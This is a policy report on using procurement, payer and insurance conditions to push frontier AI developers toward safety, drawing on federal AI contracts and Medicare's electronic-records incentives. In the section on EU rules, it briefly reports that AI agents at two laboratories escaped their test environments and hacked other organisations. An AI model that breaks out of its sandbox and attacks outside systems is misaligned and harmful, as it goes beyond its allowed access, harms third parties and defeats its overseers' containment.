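# How government buyers, insurers and payment rules can put safety conditions on frontier AI developers

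## What are purchaser and payer conditions?

Governments, large companies and insurers can change how a supplier behaves, without a law ordering the change, by adding requirements to the terms on which they buy, reimburse or insure. A *purchaser condition* is a requirement that a supplier must meet to sell to a given buyer. A *payer condition* is a requirement attached to money that a third party, such as a public health programme, puts towards someone else's purchase. Both have a long history in defence, health care and computer security. Some policy researchers now see them as a way to make frontier AI developers take more care over safety. These developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Few laws bind them directly, and the laws that do leave gaps.

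### Four kinds of requirement

A *direct mandate* is a legal duty that applies to a company regardless of who its customers are. For example, food-hygiene law requires a café to keep its meat cold, and an inspector can close a café that does not.

Purchaser conditions bind only suppliers that want the purchaser's business. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives the examples of Walmart and Apple, whose purchasing rules cover their suppliers' labour conditions, environmental record and product quality. No statute obliges a factory to follow Apple's rules, but a factory that refuses them loses Apple's orders, which for some factories is worse than a fine. Governments also set conditions on their suppliers, on a larger scale. The paper describes the US military, which has an annual budget of $916 billion, as the largest single customer in the world. The military's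 suppliers work under detailed rules on safety, performance and reporting.

A payer condition involves three parties. For example, an American student can use a federal grant to help pay for college, but only at a college that a recognised accreditor has approved. The government buys nothing from the college. The college can refuse to take part, but it would then lose the students who depend on grants. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, has similar power over hospitals.

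An *insurer's condition* is a requirement that a customer must meet to get cover, or to get it more cheaply. Tomei and colleagues report that when insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, owners made improvements such as new roofs and used them to negotiate better rates. Insurers that cover cyberattacks cut premiums for firms with good defences and turn away firms with poor ones. An insurer pays when a covered loss occurs, which gives it a motive to check its customers' precautions. An ordinary buyer may lack that motive. Scholars who study how insurers influence their customers' precautions call it regulation by insurance.

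### How a condition reaches an AI developer

Suppose a US agency wants software to sort letters from citizens. It buys this from an integrator, a firm that builds systems out of other companies' parts. The integrator's product sends each letter over the internet to a frontier developer's model. The agency has no contract with the developer, but it still wants to know within three days if someone breaks into the developer's systems.

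The agency first writes that wish into its call for bids, as either a floor or a discriminator. A *floor* is pass-or-fail, so a bidder that will not promise three-day notice cannot win. A *discriminator* only improves a bidder's score, so a firm that refuses can still win on price or quality. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that a discriminator often has more force at first, because bidders compete for the extra points before anyone has announced a mandate. It also tends to become a floor. FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, began as guidance to agencies and quickly became nearly essential for cloud companies that wanted federal customers.

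The integrator accepts the term when it signs, but it needs the developer to make the same promise, because a break-in at the developer would show up first in the developer's own logs. A *flow-down* is a contract term that a supplier must pass on to its own subcontractors and suppliers. The Department of Energy's 2026 clause on "unbiased AI" includes a flow-down that covers subcontractors at every tier. Where the government demands no flow-down, Tillipman expects contractors to write their own, because they answer to the government for failures in their supply chain. She thinks they will push requirements such as incident reporting, cooperation with audits and limits on training with government data into resale agreements and the terms of access to a model. A developer that has never signed a government contract can end up under the government's conditions this way. If the developer finds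 it simpler to give every customer three-day notice than to run a separate process for federal work, private customers get the notice too. This effect of one buyer's condition on what everyone else buys is called *spillover*.

How much the developer agrees to depends on bargaining power. A large cloud company that resells the model can press for changes, while a small integrator mostly takes the developer's standard terms or picks another model. If an agency makes three-day notice a minimum requirement and no developer will give it, the agency will have no honest bidders.

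The agency also needs a way to check that the supplier meets the condition. An *attestation* is the supplier's own signed statement that it does. It costs little, but the agency learns only what the supplier knows and chooses to disclose. An *independent assessment* is a check by someone other than the supplier, such as an audit firm or a government laboratory. It takes time and money, and it requires skills that few purchasing offices have. As Tillipman notes, agencies generally cannot judge from scratch how good a new model is at hacking, so they rely on central testers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department, already plays this role for AI. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and had reported more than 40 assessments by May 2026. In March 2026 it agreed to support the platform on which the General Services Administration,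 the government's central purchasing agency, lets other agencies try out AI systems.

If the integrator breaches a condition, the agency may withhold payment, end the contract or hold the failure against it in later bids. A false attestation can be more dangerous than a late notice, because the False Claims Act lets the US government sue companies that knowingly make false claims for its money. Such a case depends heavily on whether the falsehood was material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay. The Energy Department tried to settle that point in advance by declaring compliance with its AI principles material to both award and payment. In the letter-sorting case, the integrator faces these consequences first because it signed the contract with the agency. The developer faces them only to the extent that its own contract with the integrator provides.

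### The direct rules in December 2026

Legislators could bypass this chain and bind developers by law, and the European Union has gone furthest in doing so. Under the rules described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including help with biological or chemical weapons and loss of human control.

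Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office may demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw the model from the market. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

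Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, and the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". It is less clear whether the Act covers what happens inside a laboratory before release. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. The Act exempts research, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the law applies in that way. A buyer's contract would exempt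 research only if the buyer agreed to it.

In the United States, California and New York have acted before Congress, passing laws that require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. These transparency laws let developers choose their own safety measures. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026 that would go further. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's review, describes its main terms: transparency reports from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, independent verification, whistleblower protection, and a three-year override of state frontier safety laws.

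The federal government also has a blunter tool, export controls. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to bar Anthropic from sharing two of its models with any foreign national, including its own employees, without a licence. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and could not verify users' nationality in time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The department withdrew the controls almost 20 days later, after Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to give the government access to frontier models before release. But it kept the right to reimpose them and, as Spencer Fane points out, set no criteria for doing so, which left other developers without a standard to meet to avoid similar controls. An executive order issued ten days before the controls were imposed had set up a voluntary review of new models before release.

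The most recent federal step is voluntary as well. On 29 September 2026 executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title sounds narrower than it is: as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, in whose place the White House's later statement names SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control to which they committed themselves:

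- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and after release, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

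The accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). TechSpot found no mention of consequences for a company that falls short, and noted that companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private (*Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

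The six companies' pledges gained deadlines on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by the same day. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

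A purchaser condition looks attractive when a developer has promised an outside audit but could skip it without consequence. An agency could require a completed audit for its next AI contract, so a developer that broke its promise would be ineligible.

### Advocates and critics

Tomei and colleagues make the general case for this kind of leverage. They define market governance mechanisms as tools that align financial incentives with social or economic goals, and they discuss four: insurance, auditing, procurement and the due diligence investors do before funding a company. They argue that these mechanisms are self-enforcing because money moves away from firms that fall short. They do not claim that markets can protect the public unaided, and they want a standard form of disclosure about AI systems so that buyers and insurers can compare developers' risks.

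Their model of a cautious buyer shows how far the argument carries. They write the value of an AI investment, adjusted for risk, as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the outcome might vary, and λ is the buyer's dislike of that uncertainty. Take a project with an expected return of $10 million, a σ of $6 million and a λ of 0.5. It is worth $7 million to this buyer. If an audit and better controls bring σ down to $2 million, the same project is worth $9 million, and the buyer should be willing to pay up to $2 million for them. But E(X) covers only the buyer's own returns, as the authors acknowledge, and leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone deliberately puts it in. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its accounts. It has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen.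 A government that buys on the public's behalf could count that harm, which is one reason why so much of the discussion concerns government buyers.

The paper's evidence is thinner than its theory. It relies on short case studies from outside AI, such as the property owners with new roofs, or the video-call company Zoom, which hired outside security firms and strengthened its encryption after criticism early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Zoom also faced pressure from regulators and a hostile press, so the case is weak evidence of what audits achieve alone. The paper also describes obstacles. Heavy purchasing rules can shut out small suppliers, and insurers struggle to price systems whose workings they cannot inspect, especially when many companies' products rely on the same faulty model.

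Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, has no doubt that purchasing power works on developers, but she objects to its effect on public rule-making. Officials settle the terms vendor by vendor, outsiders see only fragments of them, and the contracts do little to limit what the government itself does with AI. Tillipman calls the result inadequate as public governance. The June order added to her concern because it uses a classified benchmark to decide which models need special handling, so a company could lose federal business over a standard that neither it nor a court can examine. She wants CAISI to publish a common testing method and accredited outside assessors to carry it out, with the secret threat details in a confidential annex. CAISI lacks the money and the legal basis for that role, and she wants Congress to provide both.

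## When can a buyer change what a supplier does for everyone?

Whether a buyer's condition affects a supplier's other customers depends on how the supplier chooses to comply, and simple arithmetic predicts much of that choice.

### Leave, split or change everything

A supplier that faces a new condition has three choices. It can give up the buyer's business. It can make a separate version that meets the condition and go on selling the old one to everybody else. Or it can make the change across all its products. What each choice earns in a year depends on six quantities:

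- S, the yearly sales at stake;
- m, the profit margin on those sales;
- K, the cost of complying for this buyer only;
- F, the cost of keeping a separate version;
- D, the cost of complying across all products;
- G, the gain from other customers who value the change.

Leaving earns 0. A separate version earns mS − K − F. A company-wide change earns mS + G − D.

Take some invented numbers. The buyer spends $400 million a year and the margin is 0.5, so $200 million of profit is at stake. Complying for this buyer alone costs $20 million, complying everywhere costs $150 million, and no other customer cares about the change, so G is 0. The outcome then depends on the cost of a separate version:

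| Choice | If F is $60 million | If F is $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 0 |
| Separate version | $120 million | $30 million |
| Company-wide change | $50 million | $50 million |

The supplier makes a separate version for the buyer if F is $60 million, but changes the product for all its customers if F is $150 million.

The sales at stake add the same $200 million to both options in which the supplier stays, so they affect whether it stays but not which of the two it chooses. If the buyer spent only $100 million a year, the supplier would lose money by complying in either column, and it would leave. A big buyer can therefore keep a supplier's business for years without doing anything for the supplier's other customers. Those customers benefit when splitting the product is expensive or G is high. In the left-hand column, the company-wide change becomes the supplier's better option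 once G passes $70 million. If G is larger than D, though, the supplier had reason to make the change before the buyer asked, and the buyer deserves little credit unless its condition made the other customers care.

The cost to an AI developer of meeting a condition for only one buyer varies a great deal with the kind of condition. A developer can write different terms of use for each customer at almost no cost. A separate product costs more, but evidently not too much, since OpenAI runs ChatGPT Gov on Microsoft's government cloud, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Anthropic has Claude Gov. Other measures are hard to confine to one buyer. If a developer guards a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against theft, or tests the model for dangerous abilities before release, it has done so for every customer who uses that model. Conditions on how a developer tests and protects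 its models are therefore likely to reach other customers more readily than conditions on how a model treats a particular user.

### How large are government sales?

Government contracts are small compared with the leading developers' revenue. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If OpenAI earned that much in a single year, it would be about 0.4% of the company's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), which The Wall Street Journal put at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. OpenAI's own Pentagon deal appears to be smaller. A source told the news site The Information that it would probably bring in only millions of dollars over 15 months, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI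 Teams With AWS to Strengthen Government Partnerships*.

The best estimate of the government share comes from figures Anthropic's executives had to give in court. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models because it would not drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court that the company had expected more than half a billion dollars in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers in 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

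Anthropic's total revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Half a billion dollars is 1.5% of that nine-month total and will be a smaller share of the full year. At the end of 2025, before the growth in commercial sales since then, it would have been more than 5% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which Quartz gives as roughly $9 billion. Percentages for different developers are not exactly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price that customers pay through Amazon's and Google's clouds, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales through partners, as Sacra explains.

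These figures give a rough upper limit on what a federal condition can require. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, a little over half its revenue, so a margin of one half on government sales is a reasonable guess. Half a billion dollars of sales would then bring in $250 million a year. On financial grounds alone, Anthropic should reject any condition that costs more than that, which is about five days of its computing and infrastructure spending. An outside audit or an incident-reporting process should cost well under this limit, but a rule that delayed a new model by months would probably exceed it.

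xAI is an exception, because it belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. The US government accounted for 20.9% of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026), and no other customer accounted for more than 10%. That comes to about $3.9 billion, more than the $3.2 billion that SpaceX's whole AI segment earned, a figure in Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). But a condition in an AI contract puts only that contract at risk unless officials are willing to hold back launch contracts over it, and the government needs the launches. SpaceX has also warned investors that it might put its plans for data centres in orbit ahead of new government work, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*.

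### What the sales figures leave out

Companies often take high-profile government work as a sign that a technology supplier is trustworthy. PYMNTS gives this as one reason for OpenAI's interest in such work. A developer keeps that benefit for as long as it keeps the contract, however it complies, so in the model the benefit acts like extra sales. A certificate that other customers ask to see adds to G instead, and the developer gains from it only if the products those customers buy also meet the standard.

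Losing the government's approval can cost a supplier more than losing the government's orders. Anthropic's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, told the court that the ban had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million in total with financial institutions, and that one fintech customer had halved a $10 million contract. More than 100 business customers had written to the company in alarm. Anthropic estimated its immediate loss on Pentagon contracts at just over $150 million a year, but feared that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

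Anthropic's annualised revenue still passed $30 billion within months, according to Quartz. But a judge had suspended the ban on 26 March, so the growth does not show what a lasting ban would have cost. In October, Anthropic was still telling investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protections, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

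The direct figures also exclude sales that reach the government through other companies. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partner platforms since March 2025, and both defence contractors and ordinary software firms build Claude into their products. Figma, which makes design software, used Claude for AI features in products it sells to federal agencies. It told investors in May that the dispute might harm its government sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026).

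A condition's wording and the law behind it determine how much of this indirect business is at stake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Anthropic read the statute as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the statute gave Hegseth no power to cut the company off from every defence contractor. An appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation itself in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. An ordinary flow-down clause is narrower than the ban Hegseth announced because it applies only to work done under the contract.

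In 2025 several AI companies, including OpenAI, offered US agencies their products for $1 a year. In the model, a developer with $1 of sales at stake should stop selling to the government as soon as compliance costs it anything. But the companies presumably wanted later sales, a government customer they could cite as a reference, and civil servants who were used to their products.

OpenAI's terms have since become more generous on price. In September 2026 the company agreed to waive a licence fee that is normally $15 per user per month, and to halve its usage charges, for federal, state, local and tribal governments, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). For every million users, the waived fee would come to $180 million a year. The General Services Administration won the deal through OneGov, its strategy of buying in bulk to get large discounts (Fox Business,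 *Trump admin partners with OpenAI to equip federal employees*). The deal saves public money, but it also uses up bargaining power that could have gone into safety terms. An agency that pays no licence fee cannot threaten to withhold it, though it can still take its usage elsewhere.

### When the buyer cannot walk away

The model assumes that the buyer will stop buying if the supplier refuses. In early 2026 the Pentagon could not easily do that. Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on its classified systems, according to Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026), and Trump's order to stop using it gave the department up to six months to phase it out.

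Hegseth's threats had conflicted. He told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, but also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency powers law, to compel the company to supply its models without restrictions. On 4 March, a day after the department formally designated Anthropic a risk, one of its under secretaries wrote to the company's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By April, according to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

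In that case the government wanted fewer restrictions, but an agency that demanded a safety audit from a supplier it could not replace would have the same trouble. Competition helps the buyer. For example, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, although moving classified work to a new model takes far longer than signing a contract.

The supplier may also be able to sell to other customers instead. Franzen notes that Anthropic has at times wanted more computing capacity than cloud providers would sell it. A developer that is short of capacity can stop serving the government and sell the freed capacity to another customer, so it loses less than the full profit on the government's business. Some developers will also give up sums of this size on principle. Anthropic says it chose to forgo several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms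 linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is not far from the public-sector revenue it had expected for 2026.

### Four questions to ask of a precedent

Past purchasing conditions are a guide to AI only to the extent that their circumstances are similar, and the model helps identify which circumstances to compare. The first is how much of the market the condition covers. A supplier that refuses the condition risks losing sales to every buyer that sets the same terms, so a federal condition has more force if states, banks and hospitals copy it. Each buyer that joins also leaves fewer customers to pay for the unchanged version.

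A buyer is more likely to change what a supplier does for everyone when it is expensive to maintain a separate version for that buyer. Tillipman reports that when Congress required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, vendors found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to keep two lines. A supplier that can satisfy a rule by adding a clause to one customer's contract has no such reason to change its product for everyone else.

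If nobody checks compliance, the supplier has a fourth choice, which is to sign and change nothing. Even with a 10% chance of being caught and a $400 million penalty, again invented numbers, cheating would cost it $40 million on average and leave $160 million, more than any honest choice in the table. Checks whose results only the government sees do little for spillover, because other customers cannot reward a change they cannot verify. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that in June 2026 officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, to stop publishing reports on its model assessments while the administration put its new executive order into effect. The testing continued, but private buyers could no longer read about it.

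The last question is whether the condition outlasts a change of government. Tillipman expects federal risk frameworks to do so, citing examples such as the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules for contractors, which grew out of a 2010 executive order and are now part of its acquisition regulations. A condition that depends on the preferences of current officials is less likely to last. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists changes in the government's view of the company among the risks of selling to agencies.

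How long the condition lasts can also decide whether other customers benefit. Suppose the $150 million company-wide change in the example is a one-off cost, while the separate version costs $80 million every year ($20 million for compliance and $60 million for upkeep). If the supplier expects the condition to last one year, it will make the separate version, for a profit of $120 million instead of $50 million. Over two years, the company-wide change earns more, $250 million compared with $240 million, and its advantage grows every year after that.

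## What did Medicare's payments for electronic health records achieve?

In 2009 few American hospitals had a working electronic record system. The usual figure is 9%, although it depends on a very specific definition of a "basic" system. That year Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which used a condition on payment to move the country from paper to electronic records. Medicare and Medicaid (the public insurance programme for people on low incomes) paid hospitals and doctors if they adopted federally certified software and showed that they used it in certain ways, but the government did not choose or buy the software.

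### Paying the customers, testing the suppliers

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2017) describes HITECH as a programme of financial rewards and penalties. From 2011, hospitals and doctors could earn payments for "meaningful use" of certified software. In 2015, Medicare began cutting payments to those that fell short. Small and rural hospitals were the slowest to adopt the software and so the most exposed to the cuts, according to AJMC, a managed-care publication.

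The American Hospital Association (2017) puts the incentive programme at $27 billion. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* reports that acute care (ordinary short-stay) hospitals received $21 billion. Divided evenly among the 4,268 eligible hospitals in the study it describes, that is about $4.9 million each.

The government raised its requirements in stages. In Stage 1, hospitals and doctors mostly had to enter information such as medication lists, allergies and prescriptions into the computer. Stage 2 put more weight on sending records when a patient moved to another provider, and on letting patients see their own. Stage 3 was meant to focus on better results for patients. At each stage, hospitals and doctors attested that they had met the requirements and were then paid.

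The software had to pass a separate check. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), wrote the criteria and issued them in successive "editions". A software company had to attest that its product met them and then pass testing by an independent body that HHS had approved. Some criteria covered clinical functions, such as handling standardised drug codes, and others covered security. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* lists several of the security criteria, including automatic time-outs, encryption on users' devices and records of who did what.

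HITECH did not require any company to seek certification, and ONC still calls the programme "voluntary" in its latest rule on the subject, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). But a hospital that bought uncertified software gave up several million dollars and later faced cuts in its Medicare income, so few hospitals had reason to consider it. In the model of the supplier's choice, almost all of a record company's sales depended on certification. The 4,268 eligible hospitals were 83% of those in the study, and the doctors who could claim payments wanted certified products too.

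### Did the money work?

The best evidence on adoption comes from Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017), who took advantage of a gap in the law. Only short-term acute care hospitals could earn the hospital payments, which left 851 other hospitals as a comparison group. Using eight years of the American Hospital Association's annual survey, they measured how fast adoption grew in each group before the payments began (2008–10) and afterwards (2011–15). The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) gives the results for both groups:

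| Yearly growth in the share of hospitals with electronic records | 2008–10 | 2011–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

Growth sped up in both groups, so HITECH cannot account for all 11 points. If eligible hospitals would have gained the same 3.2 points as ineligible ones without the programme, it added the remaining 7.8 points a year, or about 39 percentage points over the five years to 2015.

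That calculation assumes that, without HITECH, growth would have sped up equally in both groups. But adoption was already rising among eligible hospitals and was almost flat among the others. New technology often spreads slowly and then quickly, so eligible hospitals might have pulled further ahead without any payments. The 7.8-point estimate could also be too low, because ineligible hospitals would have gained too if record companies improved their products to win certificates. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its exact size. The study also cannot separate the effect of the payments from that of the threatened cuts, because eligible hospitals faced both.

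The purpose of adoption was better care, but the study did not measure whether patients did better. In Medical Xpress' *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), Adler-Milstein said that, given the many challenges with the software, "it may not feel like money well spent right now", but she expected it to look worthwhile a decade later, as the systems improved. Doctors complained for years about the time they spent entering data, and ONC now cites the burden on health-care providers and developers as a reason to cut its requirements. The worst safety failures came from companies that had obtained certificates for software that did not do what the certificates implied.

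### eClinicalWorks and the 16 drug codes

eClinicalWorks was one of the country's largest sellers of record software. In May 2017 the company and several of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a government lawsuit. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the government accused the company of hiding from its certifier that the software did not meet the criteria.

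Certified software was supposed to retrieve any standardised drug code from a complete database, but the certification test called for only 16 codes. The government said eClinicalWorks typed those 16 directly into its software, which was enough to pass the test but left doctors without the full capability. It also said the software kept an inaccurate log of users' actions, did not reliably record imaging orders or check for drug interactions, and did not let doctors move patient data to a competitor's product as the criteria required. The company also allegedly paid customers kickbacks to promote the product, worth $392,000 according to Healthcare Dive. The settlement resolved these allegations without a court deciding whether the company was liable.

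Certification had not exposed any of this. The case began in 2015, when a whistleblower, Brendan Delaney, sued under the False Claims Act, which allows private individuals to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Delaney was a software technician who had worked for New York City's health-care access agency. The government took over the case, and he received about $30 million. A reward that large makes a company much more likely to be caught, since the people best placed to notice a rigged test often work with the software.

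eClinicalWorks had not claimed any incentive payments itself. Its customers had. A doctor who applied for a payment told Medicare or Medicaid that she was using properly certified software, and if the company had obtained the certificate by deception, her claim was false even though she believed it. The False Claims Act covers anyone who knowingly causes another person to submit a false claim, as well as the person who submits it. Gottlieb, Maida and Polacheck (2017), in *False Claims Act Settlement with eClinicalWorks Raises Questions*, describe the government's theory in those terms: the company caused its customers to submit false claims for meaningful use payments.

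In the letter-sorting example, the AI developer answered only to the integrator that had signed the government contract. The legal theory in the eClinicalWorks case could make the developer liable to the government too, but only if the government's payment depended on a stated property of the product and the developer knew the statement was untrue. The first condition was easy to meet under HITECH, because only certified software earned payments. It is less clear how the theory would apply in a weaker case, because eClinicalWorks settled before a court could rule on it.

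The settlement also imposed duties that the certificate did not. For five years eClinicalWorks had to pay an independent organisation to examine its software quality controls and report to the HHS inspector general twice a year. It had to warn customers promptly about safety problems, give them updated versions free and let them move their data to a competitor without charge. The chief executive and two other founders were jointly liable with the company for nearly all of the settlement amount. A developer paid $50,000 and two project managers paid $15,000 each.

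### Practice Fusion and the opioid alert

Certified software could also do harm while working as its maker intended. Practice Fusion sold record software that showed doctors alerts while they were treating patients. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company asked an opioid manufacturer for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion pitched the deal to the manufacturer as a good return on investment, and the manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped to design it. Prosecutors identified the manufacturer only as "Pharma Co. X" (Covington, 2020).

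Practice Fusion admitted this conduct in January 2020, in the first criminal case against a maker of electronic health records. The company agreed to pay more than $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and about $118.6 million in civil settlements. The civil settlements covered alleged kickbacks, which Practice Fusion did not admit, in 13 other alert deals with drug companies. Doctors wrote numerous prescriptions between 2014 and 2019 after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped design. The published figures do not separate out the prescriptions doctors would have written anyway, so the harm to patients is hard to measure.

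Prosecutors brought the charges over the opioid alert under the Anti-Kickback Statute, which bars payments meant to win business that federal health programmes pay for. The certification rules played no part in the criminal charges. Under its agreement with prosecutors, Practice Fusion may not run a sponsored alert until an independent body has reviewed and approved it. The company also had to publish the evidence, and *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont, links to a website with more than 400 documents.

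The civil settlement did include a certification claim. Software certified under the 2014 edition had to let users create standard summaries of all their patients' records, so that a doctor could take the data elsewhere. The government alleged that several versions of Practice Fusion's software could not do this when the company certified them. It also alleged that the company later switched the feature off, which even an honest test before certification would not have detected, and that doctors therefore had to ask Practice Fusion for their own patients' data.

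Another company, Greenway Health, had already settled a False Claims Act case for $57.25 million, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2020). The three settlements total about $357 million, or 1.3% of the $27 billion programme. This is the amount the government recovered, which may be far less than the amount of fraud. All three cases came years after the payments began.

### Why Congress acted against information blocking

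HITECH paid hospitals and doctors to keep electronic records but gave them and their suppliers much less reason to share those records. A hospital could keep patients by making it awkward to send their files to a competitor, and a software company could keep customers by making it hard for them to leave with their data. The certification criteria required an export function, but the Practice Fusion allegations suggest that a company can build the function and then keep customers from using it.

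In 2016 Congress responded with the 21st Century Cures Act, which bans *information blocking*. The term covers practices likely to interfere with access to, or exchange or use of, electronic health information, unless the law requires them or an exception applies, such as one for protecting privacy. The inspector general can fine developers of certified software, and networks that exchange records, up to $1 million per violation. ONC can also remove a developer from the certification programme. HHS OIG and ONC's *Enforcement Alert* (2025) gives as one reason for enforcement that information blocking puts taxpayers' investment in electronic records at risk.

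These penalties are stricter for suppliers than for their customers. A developer breaks the rule if it knows, or should know, that a practice is likely to interfere with access to information. A doctor or hospital breaks it only if they know that the practice is both unreasonable and likely to interfere, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) explains. Doctors and hospitals do not face the fines, but they can lose Medicare money.

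The ban is a direct mandate, but its hold on software companies depends on the payer condition. It covers developers only if they offer certified products, so a developer could escape it by giving up its certificates, but would lose most of its customers. Tying the ban to certification let Congress regulate how companies behave after the sale, which the certification test could not do.

Enforcement was slow. The inspector general's rule on fines took effect in September 2023, almost seven years after the Act, and HHS finalised the penalties for health-care providers in 2024. When HHS announced a crackdown in September 2025, the inspector general had still not announced an investigation or penalty under the 2023 rule, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS announces information blocking enforcement “crackdown”*. In February 2026 ONC said it had begun sending letters of nonconformity to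 record-software developers, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

Information sharing shows some signs of improvement. Olsen (2026), in *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*, reports that fewer of the organisations that pass records between providers now complain of information blocking, although ONC said that some companies may still do it frequently. The number of records moving through TEFCA, a national framework for exchanging them, has also grown sharply, according to Olsen (2026), in *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts*. Neither trend isolates the effect of the law, since exchange was likely to grow anyway as hospitals' systems matured.

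### How the programme fares as a precedent

HITECH does well on the four questions for judging a precedent, with one large weakness. The condition covered most of the market. Companies had little reason to make a separate uncertified version, because few customers wanted one. Ineligible hospitals adopted electronic records faster after 2011 than before. This is consistent with the condition spilling over to them, but the general trend could also explain it.

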